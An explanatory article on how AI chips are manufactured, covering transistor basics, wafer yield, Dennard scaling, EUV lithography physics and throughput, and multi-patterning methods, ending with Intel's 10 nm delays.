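# Semiconductor fabrication limits and AI compute: EUV lithography, multi-patterning and 3D transistor stacking

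## How is an AI chip made?

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a package of silicon built to do the arithmetic of AI models. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Large AI models run on many chips at once, and most companies that build these models want more chips than they can get. By late 2025, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI.

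Semiconductor fabrication turns blank discs of silicon into chips. Nvidia and Google design AI chips and send the designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures other companies' chips. For AI chips, the foundry is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC prints its finest patterns with machines that only ASML, a company in the Netherlands, makes. TSMC's manufacturing affects how fast each AI chip is and how many are made.

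### Switches, arithmetic and memory

A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. Current can flow from one terminal (the source) to another (the drain) through a short strip of silicon called the channel. A very thin insulator separates the channel from a third terminal, the gate. Silicon is suitable because it is a semiconductor, and traces of phosphorus or boron change how well it conducts, according to ASML's *The building blocks of technology*. In an n-type transistor, a positive voltage on the gate pulls electrons into the channel and current flows. Removing the voltage stops the current. A p-type transistor does the opposite, conducting when the gate voltage is low.

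Chips use the two types together. In an inverter, a p-type transistor sits between the power supply and an output wire, an n-type sits between that wire and ground, and a single input connects to both transistors' gates. A high input switches on the n-type, which pulls the output low, and a low input switches on the p-type, which pulls it high, so the output is always the opposite of the input. Four transistors in a similar arrangement make a NAND gate, whose output is low only when both its inputs are high. Any logical function, including addition, can be built from NAND gates. A circuit that multiplies two binary numbers is a grid of simple gates feeding rows of adders, and the grid grows roughly with the square of the number of digits.

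That last fact matters for AI because running a model mostly involves multiplying pairs of numbers and adding the results. The usual measure of a chip's speed is FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second), but a FLOP/s figure means little without the number format, since shorter numbers need smaller multipliers. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that halving the precision roughly doubles the speed. Nvidia rates Rubin, its 2026 GPU, at up to 50 petaFLOP/s (50 million billion operations a second) in NVFP4, a 4-bit format. Rubin has 336 billion transistors and does its multiplying and adding mainly in 896 blocks that Nvidia calls Tensor Cores.

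The same inverters can also make memory. When two are connected in a ring, with each one's output going to the other's input, the ring has two stable states, which stand for 0 and 1 and last as long as the power is on. Two more transistors connect the ring to the wires that read and write it. This is static random-access memory (SRAM), and it sits on the processor itself, close to the arithmetic circuits. SRAM is fast but takes up a lot of space. Each bit needs six transistors, so one megabyte needs about 50 million. Dynamic memory (DRAM) uses one transistor and a tiny capacitor per bit, so it holds far more data in the same area, but it is slower, and its charge leaks away, so other circuits must keep refreshing it. An AI accelerator keeps the numbers it is working on in SRAM and most of the model in DRAM, which is on separate chips.

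### One wafer, layer by layer

According to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*, designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer. The designers produce a detailed plan of every layer of the chip, which is then used to make the masks. A mask, or reticle, is a plate that carries the pattern for one exposure, much like a stencil. Light spreads as it passes fine shapes, which blurs the image, so engineers distort the shapes on the mask to compensate.

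The wafer is a disc 300 mm across, sliced from a cylinder of very pure silicon and polished extremely smooth. The foundry processes the whole disc at once, so it can make trillions of transistors in a reasonable time.

To make a layer of wiring, for example, the foundry first deposits a thin film of insulator on the wafer and coats it with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it. A lithography scanner then uses ultraviolet light to project the mask's pattern onto the resist at a quarter of its original size. The scanner prints one rectangle at a time, moving the wafer between exposures, until copies of the pattern cover the wafer. Developing the resist washes away the parts that the light changed or, in the less common kind of resist, the parts it didn't. Etching with a reactive gas or a chemical bath then cuts trenches into the insulator where the resist is gone. The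 foundry strips off the remaining resist, cleans the wafer, fills the trenches with metal and polishes off the excess, leaving a flat surface for the next layer.

Chipmakers build the transistors first, at the bottom, then add the wiring in layers above them. The transistors need one step that the wiring does not. An implanter fires charged atoms into the silicon to adjust how it conducts, while resist shields the areas that should not change.

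In the 2026 interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, counted about 70 layers of lithography on a 3 nm wafer. About 20 of them use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which prints the finest detail. The other 50 have larger features, so older machines can print them with deep ultraviolet light. Each pattern has to align with the ones beneath it to within about 3 nm, less than a thousandth of the width of a red blood cell (7,000 nm).

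 The cell is more than 2,000 times as wide as the permitted error.

Making a chip takes thousands of steps and more than three months, according to Li (2023) in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*. ASML's *How microchips are made* gives a figure of up to four months. Even a foundry with idle machines would therefore need months to fill a surge in orders.

### Nodes, dies and yield

Foundries sell their manufacturing processes in generations, or nodes, with names such as "3 nm" (TSMC's N3) and "2 nm". No feature on a 3 nm chip measures 3 nm, and the smallest features on the most advanced chips are roughly a few dozen nanometres. The names already didn't match the dimensions in the mid-2000s, when some transistor gates at the 65 nm node were as short as 25 nm and the distance from one line to the next could exceed 130 nm. A smaller number still means that more transistors fit in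 the same area and that each uses less power. Rubin uses a 3 nm process, while its predecessors Hopper and Blackwell use TSMC's 4N and 4NP processes.

When the last layer is finished, a diamond saw cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies. One exposure can print several small dies, but a die cannot easily be larger than the area the scanner exposes at once. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D*, a machine for the 5 and 3 nm nodes, exposes at most 26 by 33 mm (858 square mm) at a time, which engineers call the reticle limit. AI chip designers make dies close to this limit, and each of the two processor dies in a Rubin is about as big as it allows.

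Large rectangular dies leave unused space around the edge of a round wafer. A 300 mm wafer has enough area for 82 dies of 858 square mm, but only about 64 whole dies fit on it.

Not all 64 will work. Yield is the share of dies that do, and a stray particle or a slight misalignment is enough to spoil one. Hence the air in a chip factory, where ASML puts the usual standard at no more than ten particles of 100 to 200 nm per cubic metre. The number of steps makes things worse: if a wafer went through 1,000 steps and each spared 99.9% of the dies, only 37% would survive. Size matters too. In the simplest model, where defects fall at random, the yield of a die with area *A* is

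yield = e^(−*A* × *D*)

where *D* is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. With an illustrative 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 42% of dies at the reticle limit would be free of defects, against 81% of dies a quarter that size. Designers of large chips soften the blow by including spare units, so that they can switch off a broken one and still sell the die.

### From dies to an accelerator

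An AI accelerator has three main parts: one or more logic dies, which do the arithmetic; high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of DRAM dies placed beside the logic; and the package that connects them. Most designers use a TSMC packaging method called CoWoS.

Rubin shows why the memory has to be so close. Its HBM holds up to 288 gigabytes and delivers up to 22 terabytes a second. At 50 petaFLOP/s, Rubin can perform about 2,300 operations for each byte that arrives. If a model needs fewer operations per byte than that, the arithmetic units wait for data, and a faster logic die would not help.

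Epoch AI estimates that the foundry makes the logic dies roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages them about eight weeks before it ships, so the HBM must arrive by then.

### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, projected that the number of components on a chip would double every year and reach 65,000 by 1975. The industry kept to that pace, and in 1975 Moore slowed the forecast to every two years, as the Computer History Museum's *1965* recounts. This is Moore's law, which is an observation about the industry, not a law of physics. A Rubin die has about 168 billion transistors. That is a doubling every 2.4 years from 65,000 in 1975, though part of the growth came from larger dies.

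For three decades, shrinking transistors made them faster without increasing the heat per square millimetre. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) set out the relationships behind this, now called Dennard scaling, in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*. If a transistor's length, width and voltage all fall to 0.7 of their original values, its area halves. Its capacitance, the charge it takes per volt, also falls to 0.7, and it can switch about 1.4 times as often. Power is capacitance times voltage squared times frequency, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half. Because power and area both halve, the heat per square millimetre stays the same.

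Dennard scaling failed between about 2005 and 2007 because voltages stopped falling. Horowitz, in *Scaling, Power and the Future of CMOS*, points to the thermal voltage, which governs how sharply a transistor turns off. It depends only on temperature, so it does not shrink with the transistor. Lowering the operating voltage much further would either slow the transistor or let current leak through it when it should be off. With the voltage fixed, the same shrink halves the area but reduces power only to 0.7 of its previous level, which means about 40% more heat per square millimetre even if the chip runs no faster.

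So clock speeds levelled off at a few gigahertz, and designers used the extra transistors to add more units that work in parallel. This suits AI well, since most of the multiplications in a model can be done at the same time. Heat is still a problem, however, and a single AI chip now draws around 1,000 watts.

### How fabrication limits AI compute

The quantities so far combine into one identity:

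**new AI compute per year = wafers per year × dies per wafer × yield × FLOP/s per die**

If a wafer holds 64 Rubin dies and 60% of them work, it yields enough dies for 19 accelerators. Each working die contributes half of its package's 50 petaFLOP/s in NVFP4, so the wafer yields 960 petaFLOP/s in total.

Fabrication can limit AI compute through the quality of each die or the number of working dies. If transistors stop getting smaller or more efficient, dies improve only through better design. The supply of working dies is limited if there are too few machines or factories, or if too many dies fail. Quality and quantity can trade off, since a newer node may give a better die but a lower yield while the foundry is still learning to run it.

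Recent growth in AI computing power seems to have come about equally from more chips and better performance per chip. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, while performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. If performance per chip has stayed on that trend since 2024, the number of chips sold has also grown nearly 1.6-fold a year. This split is rough because the figures count a whole package as one chip, so moving from one die to two counts as better performance even though it uses twice the silicon. Some of the gain per chip also came from shorter number formats.

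The identity also counts only logic dies, but a die adds no compute without HBM and a packaging line to join the two.

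## How does EUV lithography print smaller features?

A lithography scanner's resolution limits how closely a foundry can pack transistors, and its speed limits how many wafers the foundry can process. The extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light that prints the finest layers has a wavelength of only 13.5 nm. It is hard to produce, and almost everything absorbs it, so much of the engineering in an EUV machine goes into making enough light and getting some of it to the wafer.

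### The Rayleigh criterion

The finest pattern that a scanner can print in one exposure follows from a short formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

**half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA**

Pitch is the distance between the centers of neighboring lines, so the half-pitch is the width of one line when lines and gaps are equally wide. λ (lambda) is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect. It is the sine of half the cone's angle, multiplied by the refractive index of whatever lies between the optics and the wafer (1 for a vacuum, about 1.44 for water). k₁ is a number without units that ASML describes as covering everything else in the process that can improve resolution, such as how light strikes the mask.

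ASML gives 0.25 as the physical limit of k₁. This limit comes from the way a mask with fine, evenly spaced lines splits a beam of light into several beams. One beam goes straight on, and the others leave at angles on either side of it. These angles widen as the lines get closer together. If P is the pitch on the wafer, neighbouring beams are λ/P apart on the same scale as NA.

A single beam lights the wafer evenly, so it can't print lines. Two overlapping beams reinforce each other in some places and cancel out in others, which produces bright and dark stripes. The optics must therefore catch at least two neighbouring beams.

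Suppose the light strikes the mask head-on. The straight beam passes through the centre of the optics, and the next beam gets in only if λ/P is no more than NA. The finest pitch is therefore λ/NA and the half-pitch is λ/(2 × NA), which is a k₁ of 0.5. Engineers can print finer patterns by tilting the light so that the straight beam enters at one edge of the optics and the next beam enters at the opposite edge. The optics extend NA on either side of their centre, so the two beams can now be 2 × NA apart. The finest pitch falls to λ/(2 × NA) and the half-pitch to λ/(4 × NA), which is a k₁ of 0.25. If the pattern is any finer, the second beam misses the optics and the light reaching the resist contains no stripes, so a better resist would not recover them.

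This limits how close together the lines can be. A heavier exposure can make each line thinner but cannot fit another line in between, so chipmakers sometimes build one layer from several exposures.

Typical values for the two kinds of machine are:

| | DUV immersion | Low-NA EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Wavelength | 193 nm | 13.5 nm |
| NA | 1.35 | 0.33 |
| k₁ in practice | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Half-pitch | 40 nm | 13 nm |
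| Half-pitch at k₁ = 0.25 | 36 nm | 10 nm |

DUV had little room left to improve. In 2003 ASML developed immersion lithography, which projects the light through a layer of water. This raised the NA to 1.35, whereas without the water it could not exceed 1. With k₁ already at 0.28, perfecting everything else would have reduced the half-pitch only from 40 to 36 nm.

EUV optics collect a much narrower cone of light, which on its own would make the image about four times coarser. But the wavelength is 14 times shorter, so the half-pitch still falls to about a third, and roughly nine times as many features fit in the same area. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* gives the resolution of a single low-NA exposure as 13 nm. ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE* gives 8 nm for newer machines with an NA of 0.55.

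### Light from exploding tin

ASML's machines make EUV light from tin, since neither lamps nor lasers can produce it directly. A generator sends tiny droplets of molten tin through a near vacuum, and a carbon dioxide laser hits each one twice. The first pulse flattens the droplet and the second turns it into a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons, as heise online's *EUV Lithography* describes. The plasma is 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*, and it gives off a burst of EUV light. Flattening the droplet first produces more light and leaves less splattered tin in the chamber. Tin contamination was one of the problems that kept EUV out of production for years.

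ASML's latest commercial sources do this 60,000 times a second, though heise online gives the figure as 50,000. Little of the laser's energy becomes useful light. The lasers reach up to 40 kilowatts, while the strongest source in industrial use delivers 600 watts of EUV, as van Gerven reported in *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (2026). If both figures describe the same system, about 1.5% of the laser power becomes EUV.

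For years, the light source was too weak for EUV machines to be worth buying. ASML's first prototype machine, in 2010, had a one-watt source, which let chipmakers experiment but not manufacture. By 2018, ASML's source had reached 250 watts, enough to expose 125 wafers an hour, and chipmakers could start volume production. A prototype source delivered 500 watts by 2022.

In April 2025 ASML demonstrated a 1,000-watt EUV source. The biggest change was raising the droplet rate to 100,000 a second. ASML also used stronger laser pulses and added a third pulse, so that two pulses shape the droplet before the last one heats it. Each droplet yields 10 millijoules of EUV light, the same as in a 600-watt source with 60,000 droplets a second, so power rose in proportion to the droplet rate. Getting the same light from each droplet at the higher rate presumably required the other changes.

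Michael Purvis, ASML's lead technologist for the source, told Reuters that this was not a trick that worked only briefly. It is still a research result, but ASML expects the technology to be ready for mass production by 2030. According to heise online, the company has a clear path to 1,500 watts and sees no fundamental reason to rule out 2,000.

### Mirrors, mask and moving stages

Air absorbs EUV light, so the light has to travel through a vacuum. Glass absorbs it too, which rules out lenses. Ordinary mirrors also work poorly, because a single surface reflects very little of the EUV light that strikes it nearly head-on.

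The German company ZEISS makes the mirrors that ASML uses instead. Each mirror has more than 100 thin layers, alternating between molybdenum and silicon. A pair of layers is about 7 nm thick, roughly half the light's wavelength. Every boundary between layers reflects a little of the light, and this spacing makes the reflections reinforce one another. The best mirrors of this kind reflect about 70% of the light. They also have to be extremely smooth, because bumps scatter light and blur the image. ASML says that if one of its mirrors were the size of Germany, the tallest mountain on it would be 1 mm high.

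The first mirror, called the collector, gathers light from the plasma and sends it to the illuminator, a set of mirrors that shapes the beam and controls the angles at which it meets the mask. The mask is also a mirror, with the chip's pattern in a light-absorbing film on its surface. Six more mirrors then project the pattern onto the wafer at a quarter of its size. With at least two mirrors in the illuminator, the light reflects about ten times in total.

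If each mirror reflects 70% of the light, ten reflections leave 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, of the original. The true figure may well be lower. Larry Melvin, an engineer at the chip software company Synopsys, told the trade magazine Semiconductor Engineering that each mirror absorbs roughly 40% of the light. At that rate, ten mirrors would leave 0.6%. ASML does not disclose how much light gets through.

Because an EUV mask is a mirror, the light has to arrive at a slight angle, or the reflected beam would run straight back into the incoming one. At that angle, the edges of the mask's absorbing film cast shadows. *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI* (Mukhopadhyay, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists shadowing among the effects that make EUV masks harder to design than older ones. Microscopic defects can also distort the reflected light and ruin the pattern. A blank EUV mask, which has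 no pattern yet, costs about $100,000. Harry Levinson, an independent lithography expert, told Semiconductor Engineering that the price is high mainly because so many blanks fail.

The machine lights only a narrow strip of the mask at a time. To print a full field of 26 by 33 mm, it sweeps the mask through the light in one direction while the wafer moves in the opposite direction at a quarter of the speed. ASML's speed rating for an earlier model is based on 96 fields per wafer. That is more than the 64 whole dies of this size that fit on a wafer, because the scanner also exposes incomplete fields around the edge.

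At 220 wafers an hour, the machine has at most about 0.17 seconds for each of those 96 fields, even if swapping wafers took no time. During that time the mask has to travel 132 mm, stop and get ready to sweep back. The machine saves time by using two wafer stages, so it can measure one wafer while it exposes another. Patterns from two different machines still line up to within 0.9 nm, according to van Gerven in *ASML’s high-NA EUV technology is seeping into low-NA tools*.

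### Dose and wafers per hour

The resist needs a certain amount of light, called the dose, to change properly. Engineers measure it in millijoules per square centimetre of wafer (mJ/cm²). A brighter source delivers the dose sooner, and a less sensitive resist needs a higher dose, so a figure for wafers per hour means little unless the dose is also stated.

A higher dose means fewer wafers an hour. ASML rated the NXE:3400C, an older machine from 2019, at 170 or more wafers an hour at 20 mJ/cm², but only 135 or more at 30 mJ/cm². That is about 21.2 seconds per wafer at the lower dose and 26.7 at the higher one. The additional 10 mJ/cm² added 5.5 seconds, so the first 20 must have taken about 11. The other 10 seconds went on steps other than exposure, such as moving the stages and swapping wafers.

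The same two ratings give a rough estimate of how much light reached the wafer. The 96 fields cover 824 square centimetres, so an extra 10 mJ/cm² amounts to about 8.2 joules. Delivering that in 5.5 seconds takes 1.5 watts. If the machine's source produced 250 watts, the level ASML reached in 2018, only 0.6% of the light got to the wafer. Melvin's figure for ten mirrors gives the same result, but the match is partly luck because other parts also absorb light.

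ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 rates its current low-NA machine, the NXE:3800E, at 220 wafers an hour, although the chief executive says 230 in an interview in the same report. The rating is for a dose of 30 mJ/cm², at which the previous model managed 160. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E* attributes the improvement to faster stages and a stronger source. Both were necessary, since the NXE:3400C spent 10 seconds per wafer on work other than exposure, which would have limited it to about 350 wafers an hour even with an infinitely bright source.

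ASML plans to reach 330 wafers an hour by 2030 with the 1,000-watt source, and van Gerven projects 400 to 500 eventually. At 500 an hour, each wafer would take 7.2 seconds in total. That is less than the NXE:3400C spent per wafer on tasks other than exposure, so faster stages will matter as much as brighter light. An ASML spokesperson told heise online that the scanner will have to move its masks faster and withstand the higher power permanently.

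These rates carry straight through to AI compute, because they determine how many EUV machines it takes to supply a gigawatt of AI chips.

### Electricity use

An NXE:3800E used 5.5 kilowatt-hours per wafer pass in 2025, according to ASML's *Reporting on sustainable long‑term value creation*. At 220 passes an hour, that is about 1.2 megawatts. TechInsights' *EUV Lithography* gives a maximum of 10.2 gigawatt-hours a year per machine, which averages nearly the same power over the year. Semiconductor Engineering's figure of several hundred kilowatts looks too low for current models.

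Only about one part in a million of this electricity reaches the wafer as EUV light. A dose of 30 mJ/cm² over 96 fields adds up to 25 joules, while 5.5 kWh is about 20 million joules.

ASML has cut the energy used per wafer pass by 57% since 2018, though it missed its 2025 target of 5.1 kWh. It wants to cut energy use by another 30–40% over the next five to ten years. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States are developing a thulium-based laser that they believe could be five to ten times as efficient as today's carbon dioxide lasers, but they haven't yet shown that it can work inside a production machine.

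A single EUV machine uses 10.2 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, enough to supply about 1,000 American homes, so TechInsights' comparison of EUV machines to entire cities is a stretch for one machine. TechInsights estimates that EUV accounts for only about 11% of a chip factory's electricity use.

EUV exposure also uses little energy compared with the finished chips. A 3 nm wafer with about 20 EUV layers needs around 110 kWh of EUV exposure if each layer takes one pass, or about 6 kWh for each of the 19 Rubin accelerators in the earlier example. A chip that draws 1,000 watts uses that much in six hours.

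### Random defects

A pattern well within the Rayleigh limit can still print badly because light arrives as separate photons, and the number that land on any one spot depends partly on chance. Engineers call this random variation shot noise, and they call the faults it causes stochastic defects.

EUV makes the problem worse in two ways. Each EUV photon carries 14 times as much energy as a photon of 193 nm light, so the same dose contains a fourteenth as many photons. The features are also smaller, so each receives fewer photons. At 30 mJ/cm², about 20 EUV photons land on every square nanometre, so a 13 by 13 nm square receives about 3,400. At the same dose of 193 nm light, a 40 by 40 nm square would receive about 470,000.

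If the resist absorbs a fifth of these photons, the small EUV square absorbs about 690. Random counts like this typically vary by about the square root of their average, so this one varies by about 26, or 4%. The percentage grows as the area shrinks. A patch of 3 by 3 nm at the edge of a line absorbs about 37 photons, give or take 6, a variation of 16%. This variation makes the edge uneven along its length, which engineers call line-edge roughness.

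Larger, rarer fluctuations can destroy a feature. A hole that should connect two layers may fail to open, or two neighbouring lines may merge. Suppose a hole fails whenever it absorbs at least 20% fewer photons than the average of 690. Each hole would then have about a 3 in 100 million chance of failing, so a die with 10 billion such holes would have about 300 failures. A Rubin die has 168 billion transistors to connect.

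More light makes failed holes much rarer. If the foundry doubles the dose and uses a resist half as sensitive, so that the holes stay the same size, the average rises to 1,380 photons. On the same assumptions, only about one die in 12,000 would then have a failed hole. Real resists do worse than this simple model because the chemical reactions that follow the exposure are also random.

Doubling the exposure dose from 30 to 60 mJ/cm² on the NXE:3400C would have added about 16 seconds per wafer and reduced throughput from 135 wafers an hour to about 83. A foundry can therefore lose output to slower exposure as well as to failed dies.

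A better resist would ease this conflict, and several companies are trying to make one. A resist should print fine detail, leave smooth edges and need little light, but improving two of these often makes the third worse. Rich Wise, a vice president at the equipment maker Lam Research, told Semiconductor Engineering that published results often focus on two and neglect the third. Metal-oxide resists absorb EUV light more strongly, so they waste fewer photons, but they can be sensitive to small changes in the process, and traditional versions need a higher dose. The company Irresistible Materials instead uses molecules about a tenth the size of those in existing resists. Levinson sees limited room for further progress with chemistry, since resist molecules are now a noticeable fraction of the size of the features. He thinks the industry will also need more photons per square centimetre.

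Better mask designs can recover some of the lost accuracy without more light. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, from NVIDIA and the Belgian research centre imec, used faster software to correct mask patterns and tested the results on real wafers. Compared with conventional methods, they reduced edge placement error, the gap between where an edge should be and where it prints, by 19%. They also widened the process window, the range of conditions under which the pattern prints acceptably, by 35%.

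Those gains are useful, but they do not measure randomness alone, because edge placement error also includes misalignment between layers and errors that repeat on every wafer. A mask can correct the repeated errors but not photon noise, which differs in every exposure. A sharper image makes edges less sensitive to that noise but does not remove it.

So some of the extra light from brighter sources may go toward higher doses instead of more wafers. ASML rates its first 0.55 NA machine at a dose of 50 mJ/cm² and its current low-NA machine at 30. That is a two-thirds increase, the same as going from a 600-watt source to a 1,000-watt one. A foundry that raised its dose that much as its features shrank would need all the extra light just to expose each wafer as quickly as before.

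## What does multi-patterning do, and what does it cost?

By the mid-2010s chipmakers needed wires closer together than the 80 nm pitch that a DUV immersion scanner can comfortably print, and EUV machines were still too slow for volume production. They used multi-patterning instead, which builds up one layer's pattern in several steps. The Rayleigh criterion applies to each exposure separately, so a later step can add lines between those already printed.

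Foundries can split the pattern among several exposures, or they can expose once and then grow new lines along the sides of the printed lines. TSMC has used multi-patterning with EUV light as well, starting at 3 nm.

### Splitting a pattern over several exposures

Litho-etch-litho-etch (LELE) splits one layer's pattern between two masks. If a layer needs lines at a pitch of 40 nm, design software assigns every second line to one mask and the rest to another, so each mask has a pitch of 80 nm. The foundry covers the layer with a hard mask, a film that resists etching, and then with resist. It exposes the first set of lines, develops the resist and etches the lines into the hard mask. Then it strips the resist, applies a fresh coat and repeats these steps for the second set, placed halfway between the first lines. The hard mask now carries both sets, and a final etch copies them into the layer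 below.

The etch between the exposures is essential. If both exposures fell on the same coat of resist, the bright stripes of the second would fill the dark stripes of the first, leaving the resist evenly exposed.

Two shapes that are too close together to print in one exposure have to go on different masks. This is easy for parallel lines, but three shapes that are all too close to one another can't be split between two masks. Either the designer moves one of them or the foundry adds a third exposure.

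The weak point of LELE is overlay, which is how accurately one printed pattern lines up with another. If lines and gaps are meant to be 20 nm wide and the second set of lines lands 3 nm too far to the right, the gaps to the right of those lines shrink to 17 nm and the gaps to the left grow to 23 nm. Wires that are too close together slow each other's signals, and they may leak current or touch.

Tom's Hardware gives the overlay of ASML's NXT:2100i, an immersion scanner, as 1.3 nm. If two neighbouring sets of lines are each off by that much in opposite directions, the gap between them shrinks by 2.6 nm, or 13% of a 20 nm gap. Reaching a 20 nm pitch this way would take four exposures and leave 10 nm gaps, which the same error would shrink by 26%.

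### Growing lines on the sides of other lines

Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) avoids this error by printing the dense lines in a single exposure. The foundry prints lines at a pitch of 80 nm, etches them into a temporary film and trims these temporary lines, called mandrels, to a width of 30 nm. It then deposits a second film, 10 nm thick, over the tops and sides of the mandrels and the floor between them. An etch that cuts straight down removes this film from the tops and the floor, but most of the film on the sides remains because it is as tall as the mandrels. The foundry then removes the mandrels with a chemical that leaves the second film in place.

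Each mandrel leaves two thin walls, called spacers, one from each side, which doubles the number of lines, at a pitch of 40 nm. In self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP), the foundry then uses these lines as mandrels and repeats the process to get four times as many lines as it printed, at a pitch of 20 nm.

| | Line width | Gap width | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandrels, after printing and trimming | 30 nm | 50 nm | 80 nm |
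| After the first spacers (SADP) | 10 nm | 30 nm | 40 nm |
| After the second spacers (SAQP) | 10 nm | 10 nm | 20 nm |

*Self-aligned quadruple patterning to meet requirements for fins with high density* describes an actual process for making fins, the thin upright strips of silicon that serve as transistor channels. Two rounds of spacers reduce the starting pitch of 90 nm to 22.5 nm. Both sets of spacers were silicon dioxide, deposited roughly one atomic layer at a time. An oxygen plasma removed the first mandrels and a chlorine plasma removed the second, because each plasma had to etch away the mandrels without removing the material next to them.

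A foundry can control the thickness of such a film more tightly than a scanner can control the position of a wafer, but errors still occur. If the mandrels in the example are 32 nm wide instead of 30, the spacers on either side are 2 nm further apart. After the second round, the gaps measure 10, 12, 10 and 8 nm in turn instead of a uniform 10, an error engineers call pitch walking.

### Why the lines need cutting

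Spacers produce long parallel lines, but a circuit needs lines that start and stop in particular places. The film coats the ends of each mandrel as well as its sides, which joins the two spacers in an unwanted closed loop.

The foundry therefore needs at least one more mask. A cut mask opens small windows in the resist wherever a line should end, and an etch removes the piece of line inside each window. In some processes, the spacers define the insulation and metal fills the gaps between them. The second mask then blocks the metal where a wire should stop. Abercrombie, of the design software company Mentor Graphics, calls this the block mask. Neither the mandrel mask nor the second mask looks much like the finished circuit, since each shape on the mandrel mask becomes two.

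Cutting brings back the overlay problem. At a pitch of 20 nm, the window for a cut has to span its own 10 nm line without touching the neighbouring lines, which are 10 nm away on either side. A window 20 nm wide has 5 nm to spare at each edge. Misalignment, rounded corners and random variation all have to fit within those 5 nm.

An immersion scanner also can't print two windows in one exposure if they are much less than 80 nm apart, so cuts side by side on four neighbouring lines may need four masks. James, an analyst at TechInsights, which takes chips apart to study them, found that Intel's later 10 nm-class processes used three cut masks for the fins and four for the lowest layer of wiring. Including the exposure that printed the original lines, that wiring layer took at least five exposures.

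Foundries can loosen the tolerance on cut placement by making alternate lines from two different materials. An etch that removes only one material can cut a line of that material even if the mask opening overlaps the neighboring lines. Each material then needs its own cut mask.

These methods also limit what designers can draw. Spacer lines run in one direction and have only a few possible widths, so a wire usually turns a corner by moving to another layer. In Intel 4, its first process to use EUV, Intel also restricted line ends and the vertical connections between layers to a fixed grid. *Intel 4 Process Node In Detail* (Smith, 2022) reports that Intel found the grid improved yield and made multi-patterned EUV unnecessary for the wiring.

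### Masks, time and yield

Tom's Hardware repeats the common comparison that a 7 nm chip needs up to 34 patterning steps with DUV and nine with EUV. These numbers come from a forecast that Martin van den Brink, then ASML's technology chief, made around 2014, before anyone was producing 7 nm chips, according to a press report reposted as *[ASML] Intel to introduce EUV in 2016*. eeNews Europe's *7nm euv could ease 10nm squeeze says asml* reported that he also predicted some 7 nm layers would need as many as 13 immersion passes without EUV. ASML stood to benefit from the comparison because it was trying to sell EUV machines.

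In real processes, the saving is smaller but still large. When TSMC presented its 5 nm process in 2019, it showed a wiring layer in which one EUV mask replaced five immersion masks (Draper, 2020, *TSMC Unveils Details of 5nm CMOS Production Technology Platform Featuring EUV*). From the likely pitch of 30 nm, James estimated that immersion would take three exposures for the lines plus a couple of cut masks, or about three masks in all using SAQP with the same cuts.

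That layer was probably a favourable example. TSMC's paper said that each EUV layer replaced more than four immersion layers on average, but the talk lowered this to more than three, according to the trade site SemiWiki. A chart from the same paper supports the lower figure. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Details 5 nm* (2020) measured the chart's bars and found that the 5 nm process used 1.35 times as many masks as TSMC's 16 nm process, and would have used 1.91 times as many without EUV. If the 16 nm process used 60 masks, the 5 nm process used 81 and would have used 115 without EUV. If about 14 of the 81 were EUV masks, they replaced 48 immersion masks, or about 3.4 each. These mask counts are uncertain, and SemiWiki puts the 5 nm total at 70.

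| | With EUV | With DUV only |
|---|---|---|
| One wiring layer at TSMC's 5 nm (Draper) | 1 mask | 5 masks |
| All of TSMC's 5 nm process, relative to its 16 nm process (WikiChip Fuse) | 1.35 | 1.91 |
| All of Intel 4, relative to Intel 7 (Smith) | 0.8 | about 1.3 |

EUV removed about 29% of the masks from TSMC's 5 nm process and 38% from Intel 4. According to James, Intel 4 has 20% fewer masks than Intel 7 but only 5% fewer process steps.

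Extra masks make each wafer take longer to produce. A 3 nm wafer spends three months in the factory and goes through about 70 layers of lithography, which averages roughly 1.3 days per layer. At that pace, the 34 additional masks that TSMC avoided at 5 nm would have added about six weeks.

The extra steps also give each die more chances to fail. Each exposure involves six steps (coating, exposing, developing, etching, stripping and cleaning), so five extra exposures add 30. If 99.5% of dies survive each step, 86% survive all 30 (0.995³⁰ = 0.86), and a wafer with 64 large dies loses about nine. Thirty-four extra exposures would add about 200 steps, and 37% of dies would survive them at the same rate. To get back to 86%, the foundry would have to raise the survival rate for each step to about 99.92%.

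Multi-patterning with DUV can be the better choice when it takes only two or three exposures. An immersion scanner is cheaper than an EUV machine and faster, at 295 wafers an hour for the NXT:2100i. With two exposures per layer, it finishes about 148 wafers an hour, more than the 125 that an EUV machine processed in 2018. With five exposures, it finishes 59, and one of today's EUV machines matches the output of nearly four such scanners.

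### Intel's 10 nm and TSMC's 7 nm

Intel and TSMC both tried to make chips of roughly this density without EUV, with very different results. Intel had introduced a new process about every two years since 1999 and planned to ship its first 10 nm processors in the second half of 2016. In July 2015 it delayed volume production by a year because of multi-patterning difficulties, according to *Intel Delays Mass Production of 10 nm CPUs to 2019* (Shilov, 2018). It later delayed production again to 2018, and then, in April 2018, to 2019. By then Intel was shipping a few 10 nm chips, but too many dies were failing for larger volumes to be worthwhile.

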